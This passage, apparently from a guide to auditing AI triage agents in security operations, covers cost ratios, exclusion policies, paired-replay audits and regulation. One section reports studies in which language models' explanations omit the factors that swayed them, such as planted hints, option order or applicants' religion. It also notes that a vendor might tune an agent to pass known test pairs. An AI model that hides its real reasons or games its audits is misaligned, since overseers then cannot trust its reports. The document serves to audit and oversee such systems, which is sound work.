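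The triage system that Wei and colleagues built has a fixed rule for impossible travel. It escalates two sign-ins if they are more than 500 miles apart and the user couldn't have covered the distance in time. The rule is easy to predict, but it misses some impossible trips. London and Edinburgh are about 330 miles apart, so if a user signs in from both cities within five minutes, the rule doesn't escalate the sign-ins, although nobody can travel that fast.

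Fixed rules can also contain an unstated tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. The same system escalates an alert if any one of its checks recommends it. If three checks each wrongly escalate 10% of harmless alerts, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly escalate about 27%. That rate is reasonable if missed attacks are very damaging, but the rule doesn't state it.

A principle such as "don't lock out anyone whose absence could endanger a patient" covers cases that a list would miss, like a pharmacist filling in for a sick colleague. But one model might apply it to the pharmacist and another only to doctors. A numerical penalty avoids that ambiguity only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

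A sensible policy combines a principle that explains its purpose, costs that set the thresholds, and fixed rules that forbid actions the agent must never take. Software permissions should enforce those rules where possible, so that an agent that misreads its prompt still can't, for example, suspend a clinician's account.

### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose the London firm has told its agent to "use business context; avoid disrupting key staff." The agent must then decide who is key, and it may well go by job title. The instruction also doesn't specify how much theft the firm would risk to avoid a disruption. Worse, the agent could comply by closing the alert, which would let a preference about how to respond distort its judgment of what happened.

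An explicit version for sign-ins from new countries might look like this:

| Field | Policy |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop strangers from taking client files without costing honest staff a day's work |
| Affected people | All office staff, including directors, and the clients whose files they can open |
| Cost ratio | A missed intruder is 10 times as bad as a wrongful lockout, or 4 times if the employee has a customer meeting or deadline within four hours |
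| Evidence required | To close: a specific harmless explanation, such as a recorded trip and the employee's usual laptop. An empty search doesn't count. Only calendar entries made before the sign-in count |
| Permitted action | Above 1%, end sessions, pause bulk downloads and ask for the security key. Suspend above 47%. With a deadline, these thresholds rise to 3% and 69% |
| Owner | The sales director sets the cost ratio, and the SOC manager maintains the settings |
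| Expiry date | 5 March 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model. After that, the agent may ask for the key and escalate, but not suspend |
| Appeal route | A 24-hour phone line. A duty manager who didn't make the original decision re-examines the evidence within 30 minutes |

The 4:1 ratio replaces "key staff" and applies according to what a person would miss if locked out for the next few hours, not their rank. It therefore covers a junior payroll clerk on payday but not a director on a quiet afternoon. It counts a wrongful lockout as 25 hours of harm instead of ten. The thresholds use the earlier assumptions about how often innocent users and intruders pass the security key check.

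Calendar entries made after the sign-in don't count because an intruder who controls the account could add a fake meeting. The appeal route also requires the firm to pay somebody to answer the phone at night, a cost that wasn't apparent from the vague instruction.

### The 02:00 sign-in under the new policy

The agent estimates a 40% chance of an intruder. The saleswoman has a customer presentation coming up, which raises the threshold for suspending her account from 47% to 69%. The agent ends her sessions, pauses bulk downloads and asks for her security key, but doesn't suspend the account. Because 40% is below both thresholds, nobody has to decide whether her presentation is important enough to justify the higher one.

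If she passes the check, the chance of an intruder falls to about 7%. That is low enough to let her work but high enough to justify half an hour of an analyst's time, so the agent restores her access, keeps bulk downloads paused and escalates the alert. If the person signing in fails the check, the chance rises to about 86%, and the agent suspends the account and phones her.

If she doesn't respond, perhaps because her phone is off, her sessions stay closed, but she can sign back in with her key at any time. An intruder without the key stays locked out but still has any files they already downloaded.

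Under the old instruction, an agent could have justified almost any response. It could have left the session open because she was about to meet a customer, or suspended the account because she wasn't a director.

### Exclusions need an owner and an end date

Exclusions should have the same fields, particularly an owner and an expiry date. A SOC that grants four exclusions a month and never removes any will have 144 after three years, and some of the people who requested them will have left. If each exclusion expires after 90 days and none are renewed, only about 12 will be active at a time.

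An exclusion's owner should be someone who would have to answer for an attack it let through. That could be the director for a director's travel exemption, or the database's manager for a database folder. If the owner leaves, the exclusion should end within a month unless someone else accepts responsibility for it.

Expiry dates can cause harm too. If the exclusion for a busy database ends on a Sunday night, antivirus scans may slow the database down when no one is there to fix it. It is safer to warn the owner two weeks ahead and end exclusions during working hours. Renewal should take some thought, because an owner who can renew 40 exclusions with one click will probably do so. The SOC could show the owner how many alerts each exclusion suppressed and ask why the firm still needs it.

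### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance that private companies can choose to follow. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) lists what most incident response policies contain, including who may disconnect or shut down equipment, how to prioritise incidents, and how to measure performance. NIST recommends documenting every role in incident response and considering privacy, safety and operational risks alongside security. It also gives medium priority to recording and tracking exceptions.

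NIST wants contracts to define a provider's authority to act for the customer, including any limits on decisions such as immediately deactivating a service. A customer of a company like Blackpoint could use this guidance to get the agent's suspension threshold in writing. But NIST leaves the content of the policy to each organisation, so a firm could follow the guidance without writing down a cost ratio.

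NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) addresses AI agents more directly. It recommends that organisations make a human responsible for an AI system's actions and identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence. It also calls for confidence thresholds that show when an output is reliable enough to act on, and triggers for rolling back an AI component. Organisations should also measure how often humans override the AI, and preserve its inputs, outputs and "decision chains".

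The draft is less clear about autonomous action. Megas and colleagues treat automated blocking as a normal use of AI, but they also stress human review "before risk decisions are made". An agent that suspends accounts within two minutes fits both positions only if approving the policy in advance counts as human review. They describe their choice of priorities as subjective.

Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft during the year. It has since renamed the project to use "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, reports working sessions in April and May but still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. SP 800-61 may also change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists updating it as future work,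 along with clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use AI models. A firm turning on an agent now shouldn't wait for either document.

### Who should decide?

At a 2025 Microsoft event, a writer asked who is responsible for an AI agent's decision to disable a user or device. According to Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Security Operations*, Microsoft could show how customers would trace the data behind a decision, but was still developing separate identities for agents. Microsoft now recommends creating a separate identity for its triage agent. This helps show which agent acted, but not who chose its threshold.

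Automation moves responsibility from the human operator to whoever approved the settings, which is a good reason to record that person's name. The article suggests that liability shifts to the algorithm instead, but that can't be right, because an algorithm can't pay compensation or lose a job.

Security staff can best judge the factual questions, such as how often intruders pass the extra check. They are less suited to setting the cost ratio alone, because people usually blame them more for a breach than for a missed sale. The sales director knows what a missed presentation costs, but may notice a loss suffered by a client only if that client leaves.

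NIST's examples of who should take part in incident response include leaders, lawyers, personnel staff and the owners of affected systems, but not employee representatives or customers. NIST lists understanding the needs of people inside and outside the organisation as a desired outcome, but gives it low priority for incident response, which means it supports the work only indirectly. That priority seems too low for an agent that can lock people out.

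Security staff could reasonably estimate the probabilities while the sales director approves the cost ratio. Employee representatives should have a say in the permitted actions and the appeal route, since they are likely to hear about lockouts that managers miss. Clients can't vote on every setting, but the firm could tell them in the contract how quickly it responds to suspected theft. A client with very sensitive files could negotiate a stricter ratio for the accounts that can open them.

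Consulting so many people would not delay a suspension at 02:06, because they would be approving a policy every few months rather than each suspension. In an emergency, the SOC manager could change the policy for 72 hours and then seek approval.

If the sales director wants 4:1 for everyone and the SOC manager wants 10:1, they disagree about suspension only for cases between 47% and 69%. They can look up last quarter's alerts in that range and discuss them.

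### Does a written policy help attackers?

Attackers can use some of these details. An attacker who knew about the 500-mile rule could connect from a city 400 miles from the victim. A list of excluded folders would be even more useful, because it shows where to put malicious files.

Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. Vendors publish many of their defaults, including how long their tools take to learn a new user's habits, and attackers can probe a system to see what triggers a response. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. A SOC can't fully do the same, because its thresholds work less well once attackers know them, but it can also use controls such as security keys, which keep most intruders out even after they have read the policy.

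The firm can show different people different parts of the policy. All staff could see its purpose, the actions the agent may take and how to appeal. Only the owner, the SOC, auditors and an employee representative bound by confidentiality would see the thresholds and exclusions. Someone who appeals also needs the evidence in their own case. Telling the saleswoman that her account signed in from Japan with no trip on the calendar reveals little, since an intruder already knows where they connected from.

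Restricting disclosure doesn't help once an intruder controls an account with access to the restricted part. In Microsoft's product, anyone with the right read permissions can view the agent's lessons. An intruder who read a lesson naming the only approved file-sharing provider would know whom to imitate. An intruder who controlled an analyst's account could also try to add a lesson, so the firm should have a second person approve new ones.

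## Auditing an agent for judgments nobody recorded

An agent may behave differently from its organisation's written policy, and many organisations have no such policy. In either case, an auditor has to work out the judgments from the agent's settings and decisions. The organisation's internal audit team can do this, provided that the people who configured the agent don't check their own work.

The audit has seven steps. The early ones are cheap and show where the later, more expensive ones should look.

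| Step | Access it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every setting, exclusion and instruction | Read access to the agent and the tools that feed it | Judgments that somebody wrote down or left at the default |
| 2. Recover the implied cost ratio | Logs of the agent's confidence and actions, with outcomes | How the agent weighs missed attacks against false alarms |
| 3. Replay alerts with one detail changed | A test copy of the agent and its data | Whether that detail changes the decision |
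| 4. Sample closed alerts | The alerts, the original logs and an analyst's time | Roughly how many attacks the agent misses |
| 5. Compare error rates across groups | Outcomes linked to information about people | Who bears the errors |
| 6. Interview those affected | Their names and their trust | Harm that the logs don't record |
| 7. Report and retest | An owner who must respond, and notice of updates | Whether a correction worked and lasted |

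### Settings and the implied cost ratio

The easiest way to find unrecorded judgments is to follow one alert from the first detection rule to the final action and list everything that could have changed the result. The list includes exclusions in other products, rules that resolve alerts before the agent sees them, the prompt, stored lessons, permissions, time limits and the model version. For each entry, the auditor asks who chose it and why. If a setting matches the vendor's default and nobody can give a reason for it, probably nobody at the firm chose it.

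One exclusion may hide more alerts than 50 others combined, but the list makes every entry look equally important. To measure the difference, the auditor can ask the SOC to record for a week what each exclusion suppresses. The list also can't show how a model interprets a phrase such as "key staff", so the auditor has to look at the model's decisions too.

The second step uses the threshold formula to infer from the agent's logs how it weighs the two errors. Suppose the London firm's agent rarely suspends an account when its stated confidence is below 60% and nearly always does so above that. If its stated confidence is accurate, it treats a wrongful lockout as 1.5 times as bad as a missed intruder. But suppose the auditor checks the outcomes and finds that only 20% of the alerts it rated near 60% were real. The agent is then acting at a true probability of 20%, which means it treats a missed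 intruder as four times as bad as a wrongful lockout.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the auditor forgets that the agent has a third option. Under the firm's new policy, the agent suspends accounts only above 47% because it can ask for a security key below that. An auditor who put 47% into the two-option formula would get a ratio of about 1.1:1, although the firm chose 10:1.

Calculating the ratio separately for different kinds of staff can reveal differences that a single figure for the whole firm would hide. Suppose an agent can only suspend an account or leave it active, and it suspends junior staff's accounts above a 10% chance of intrusion but directors' accounts only above 50%. It is treating a missed intruder as nine times as bad as a lockout for junior staff, but only equally bad for directors. An auditor can't prove from the logs that rank caused the difference, because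 directors may also travel more or use different devices.

### Why not just read the agent's explanations?

Most triage agents explain their verdicts, but language models often leave out what influenced them. An auditor who only searches the explanations for mentions of rank or country may therefore miss cases where these affected the verdict.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options to nudge GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards a particular answer. The models often chose that answer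 and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong, but never mentioned the order of the options.

Models can leave the influence of ordinary personal details out of their explanations, just as they can with artificially planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs of loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model's explanations mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time, even counting those that mentioned it only to dismiss it. In one pair, the model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

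That effect was small, and in many other combinations of model and personal detail, the models did cite the detail as a reason. None of these studies tested a triage agent, and newer models may disclose such reasons more often. An auditor can use an explanation that cites nationality to decide what to test, but an explanation that omits it is weak evidence that nationality played no part.

Changing the input is a better test because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

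An AI agent ran these experiments for one or two dollars per investigation. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions of the effects of such changes. For now, an auditor who wants to know whether a detail matters should change it and observe the result.

### Replaying alerts in pairs

Suppose the auditor takes 200 past alerts about sign-ins from unfamiliar networks and makes two versions of each, identical except that one sign-in comes from Britain and the other from abroad. The agent then decides all 400 alerts.

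| | Foreign version suspended | Foreign version not suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic version suspended | 50 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Domestic version not suspended | 30 pairs | 114 pairs |

In 164 pairs, the agent made the same decision both times. If country had no effect, the other 36 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.

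If country had no effect, a result at least this large would occur about once in 16,000 audits. The effect is also big enough to matter, since the agent suspended 40% of accounts in the foreign versions and 28% in the domestic ones.

This is strong evidence that country changes the agent's decisions, so the firm can no longer claim that location plays no part. It doesn't show that the agent should ignore country, because foreign sign-ins at this firm may be more likely to come from intruders. The firm has to check its incident records and then decide whether the extra lockouts are fair.

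The auditor can now compare the explanations with the decisions. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) sorts models' reasoning by whether it relied on a factor, mentioned but discarded it, or didn't mention it. Suppose in the 30 pairs where only the foreign version led to suspension, three explanations rely on the country, five mention but discard it, and 22 don't mention it. An auditor who had read only the explanations would have found three of the 30 pairs.

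It is harder to create two versions of an incident that differ only in location when the agent can search for more evidence. If the alert lists Lagos but the sign-in log still lists Leeds, the agent may suspend the account because the records conflict. The auditor has to change the address, time zone and logs together, in a test copy that can't lock out real people. Both versions also need a plausible travel time. Somebody who signed in from London three hours earlier could be in Leeds but not in Lagos, so the Lagos version would contain real evidence of an intruder. Leaving a full day between the two sign-ins largely removes that difference.

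Language models can also give different answers to the same alert. This variation adds pairs whose answers differ in both directions, so it is unlikely to produce a split of 30 to 6, but it can hide a small effect. The auditor can run each version many times and compare the rates, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The auditor still needs a varied set of alerts, because 200 pairs made from the same ten alerts would mostly show how the agent treats those ten.

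The same method works for any other detail that looked suspicious in the first two steps. The auditor could change a director to a junior employee, a new hire to someone with ten years' service, or "3CX signed this file" to "trusted application". But an auditor who tests 20 details at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false discovery even if none of the details matters. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the significance level by the number of details tested, which gives 0.25% for 20 details. The country result would still pass easily.

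### Sampling closed alerts

Replays show what influences the agent, but not how many attacks it misses in its ordinary work. Suppose the agent closed 10,000 alerts last quarter. The auditor has analysts investigate a random sample of 300, and they find no missed attacks.

If a random sample of 300 closed alerts contains no missed attacks, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. That bound allows for 100 missed attacks among the 10,000 closures, so it would be wrong to report that the agent misses nothing. The bound is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no misses found, or 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

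The auditor can learn more from 300 reviews by taking more of them from groups where mistakes are likely. Suppose the agent closed the alert in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases after its searches returned nothing. Those 1,000 cases include 50 missed attacks, and the other 9,000 include nine.

| | Simple random sample | Sample weighted towards risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the 1,000 risky closures | 30 | 200 |
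| Reviews of the other 9,000 | 270 | 100 |
| Missed attacks the auditor can expect to find | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| Chance of finding none | 16% | Under 0.01% |

The simple sample has a one-in-six chance of missing the problem, while the weighted one is almost certain to find it. The auditor must then adjust for the weighting. The 300 reviews found ten missed attacks, all among the risky closures, which implies a miss rate of 5% in that group, or about 50 attacks. Without the adjustment, the auditor would apply a miss rate of 3.3% to all closures and estimate 330 attacks.

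But 100 reviews reveal little about the 9,000 ordinary closures. Even if reviewers find no missed attacks among them, the miss rate could still be 3%, or about 270 attacks. The weighted sample is therefore better for finding a suspected problem, and the simple one for showing that the overall rate is low.

Both samples depend on reviewers recognising the attacks in them. Tsegai and colleagues could score ALERT-BENCH because the recorded attack came with annotations, and they counted every alert that matched no annotation as harmless. A working SOC has no such annotations. If its reviewers recognise only half of the missed attacks, finding none in 300 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2%, rather than up to 1%.

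Sometimes nobody can determine whether a case was an attack, perhaps because the logs have expired. If that happens in 20 of the 300 cases and the rest are harmless, the auditor should report that between 0% and 6.7% of the sample were missed attacks. Counting the 20 as harmless would repeat the mistake of treating missing evidence as reassurance.

Planted attacks, which a testing team stages without doing damage, can partly fill the gap because the auditor knows the correct verdict for each one. If the agent closes alerts from four of 40 planted attacks, it misses roughly 10% of attacks like those. But testers tend to copy known techniques, and the agent may do worse on new ones.

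### Who bears the errors?

An overall error rate doesn't show who the errors affect. Suppose the agent wrongly suspended 30 of a firm's 100 contractors and 30 of its 900 employees last year. A contractor was nine times as likely as an employee to lose access wrongly. But the contractors made 1,000 sign-ins from new places and the employees made 900, so the agent wrongly suspended someone after about 3% of these sign-ins in both groups. The agent may be treating similar sign-ins alike while the average contractor loses far more working time. The auditor should report the error rates per person and per sign-in, because choosing between them means choosing a standard of fairness.

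Small groups are hard to assess. If only six of the 300 randomly sampled closures concern contractors, and none of the six is a missed attack, the miss rate for contractors could still be up to 39%. The auditor would need to sample more contractor closures before concluding that the agent protects contractors as well as everyone else.

Comparing people by ethnicity or religion requires information that European law specially protects. The AI Act's permission to process such data to detect bias covered only providers of high-risk AI systems until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use AI and to systems that aren't high-risk. The processing must still be strictly necessary, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. An auditor might fail that test if paired alerts with invented names would answer the same question.

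Interviews can reveal harm that the logs don't record, such as missed deadlines, and workarounds, such as borrowing a colleague's login before a trip to avoid a lockout. The auditor should choose interviewees at random from the suspension log, because people who complain are probably not typical. Individual answers should be kept from managers. Asking analysts which alerts they close without reading is also useful, particularly if the agent learns from their decisions.

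But interviews can't measure how common a problem is. A few dramatic stories are easy to remember, and a client who doesn't know an intruder took their files will report no harm. Contractors who lost their jobs after a lockout may no longer be on any staff list. The auditor can use interviews to judge how bad each error is and the samples to estimate how often it happens.

### Reporting, updates and refusals

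The audit report should describe each judgment, how the auditor found it, and who gains or loses from it. The policy's owner then has to accept, change or reject the judgment by a set date. If the agent is more lenient towards directors, for example, the firm might decide to keep that rule, but somebody has to defend it. The report should also list what the auditor couldn't test, so that readers don't assume those areas passed.

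The findings apply only to the version of the agent that the auditor tested, since a new model or a new lesson from an analyst can change its decisions. *The AI SOC's Hardest Year* (Addington, 2026) recommends systems that keep the inputs behind each decision and let the customer replay it later. *AI Governance in the SOC* (Camilotti) recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose model updates and retraining schedules.

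With both, the firm can rerun the same 200 pairs after every update. At $0.11 per alert, AIDA's cost in the ALERT-BENCH test, the model would cost $44 per run. If the split changed from 30 and 6 to 12 and 10 after a correction, McNemar's statistic would fall from 16 to about 0.2, which is no evidence of an effect. The auditor should keep some pairs secret in case the vendor adjusts the agent to pass the known ones. Running 50 fixed alerts every week could also reveal an unannounced update, once the SOC knows how much the agent's decisions normally vary.

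Some vendors will refuse access, and can have good reasons to. A prompt may be a trade secret, attackers could exploit it, and the training data may include other customers' records. Addington advises customers to insist on items such as reasoning traces, the origin of the training data and the results of simulated attacks on the system. Given the research on explanations, the reasoning traces are poor evidence of hidden judgments, and none of these items replaces a replay.

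A vendor can allow a replay without revealing its prompt. The auditor supplies the pairs, and the vendor runs them and returns the decisions. The auditor can include some real alerts from last week, with the names in them changed, to help check that the vendor used the same version as the live system. If the vendor refuses this too, the auditor can create test accounts and sign in to them from servers in different countries. That allows far fewer tests, and the contract may forbid it.

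If none of this is possible, the auditor has to report that the effect of country is unknown. The firm can then restrict the agent to actions where mistakes are tolerable, such as asking for a security key, or choose another vendor. The firm has the most power to demand testing rights before it signs a contract.

### What accuracy benchmarks leave out

Vendors may offer benchmark scores in place of access. SIABench is one of the benchmarks closest to real SOC work. It contains 25 security incidents with 229 questions, and 135 alerts that a model must classify as real or false. It is meant to test whether models can do the work of a junior analyst. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 11 language models.

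SIABench scores whether an answer is correct, and agents with the same score can make opposite value judgments. Suppose two agents each classify 115 of the 135 alerts correctly. One misses 15 attacks and raises five false alarms, while the other misses five attacks and raises 15 false alarms. Both are 85% accurate, but a hospital and a bank might reasonably prefer different agents.

SIABench also leaves out the details an auditor would want to vary. Jajodia and colleagues replaced the names of companies and users in the incidents with terms such as "an employee" so that models couldn't recall published solutions. This makes the test of skill fairer, but an auditor can't use the incidents to check whether a model treats people differently because of their names. The benchmark also assumes all the evidence is intact and available, so it doesn't test whether a model closes alerts because records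 are missing.

Other benchmarks have similar limits. As Tsegai and colleagues explain, ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether agents can answer investigation questions from security logs, and CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threats. ALERT-BENCH is more informative because its results list missed attacks and false alarms separately and it includes empty searches. But it doesn't test whether an agent would decide differently if the user were a director. An auditor could adapt any of these benchmarks by adding names, ranks and countries and replaying the alerts in pairs.

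### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Vendors may also offer certificates and audit reports, which show how a company manages its systems. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. The certificate may cover only part of a company, so a customer should check that it includes the triage agent. The standard doesn't set acceptable error rates or relative weights for missed attacks and lockouts, so a vendor could follow it carefully and still ship an agent that treats a missed attack as 50 times as bad as a lockout.

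The "SOC" in SOC 2 stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of a service provider's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data accurately. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period.

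These reports can help with the first and last steps of the audit. A Type 2 report might show, for instance, that the vendor approves every change to a prompt before release, but it wouldn't normally show whether the prompt favours directors. Camilotti similarly classes reviewing a vendor's SOC 2 report as due diligence, and says due care requires continuing human oversight of the agent's decisions.

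### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, on systems it classes as high-risk, but auditors can't rely on those duties yet. According to Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as managing workers. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Older advice may still give the original dates, as Camilotti's article does.

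Many triage agents will never be high-risk under the Act. In critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, the Act classifies AI as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to software that helps detect unauthorised access, and even to a decoy system that neutralises attacks in real time.

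Agents that can interrupt physical services are a harder case. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes software that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks, but that software only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that can isolate the computer controlling a water pump could endanger people if it did so by mistake. The amended definition of a safety component, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. The cybersecurity exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it would probably cover this agent anyway, but the Commission's examples don't settle the question.

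An agent that falls outside the infrastructure rules can still be high-risk under the employment rules, which cover AI that monitors or evaluates workers' behaviour. The Commission's draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example, but excludes systems that employers use only to protect property and company assets. An agent that looks only for intruders should therefore be outside these rules. The status of an insider-risk tool is less clear, and it would lose the exclusion if managers also used its scores in performance reviews. An auditor should check who can see the scores and how they use them.

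If such a tool fell under the employment rules, its vendor couldn't avoid them by arguing that it only does preparatory work for a human, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people. According to the draft, long or frequent suspensions from a work platform may also have effects similar to dismissal, which would bring the system that imposes them under the same rules.

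The separate rules for regulated products treat cybersecurity differently. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance identifies cybersecurity AI as potentially high-risk under those rules. An agent built into a medical device might therefore count as high-risk even if one that monitors a hospital's office accounts doesn't.

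These interpretations could change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The London firm should follow them too if it has staff in the EU, because the Act also applies to systems whose output people use there.

Vendors also have few official standards to follow. A company that meets one of the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management for AI providers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a different standard, so a vendor that presents its ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act overstates what the certificate means.
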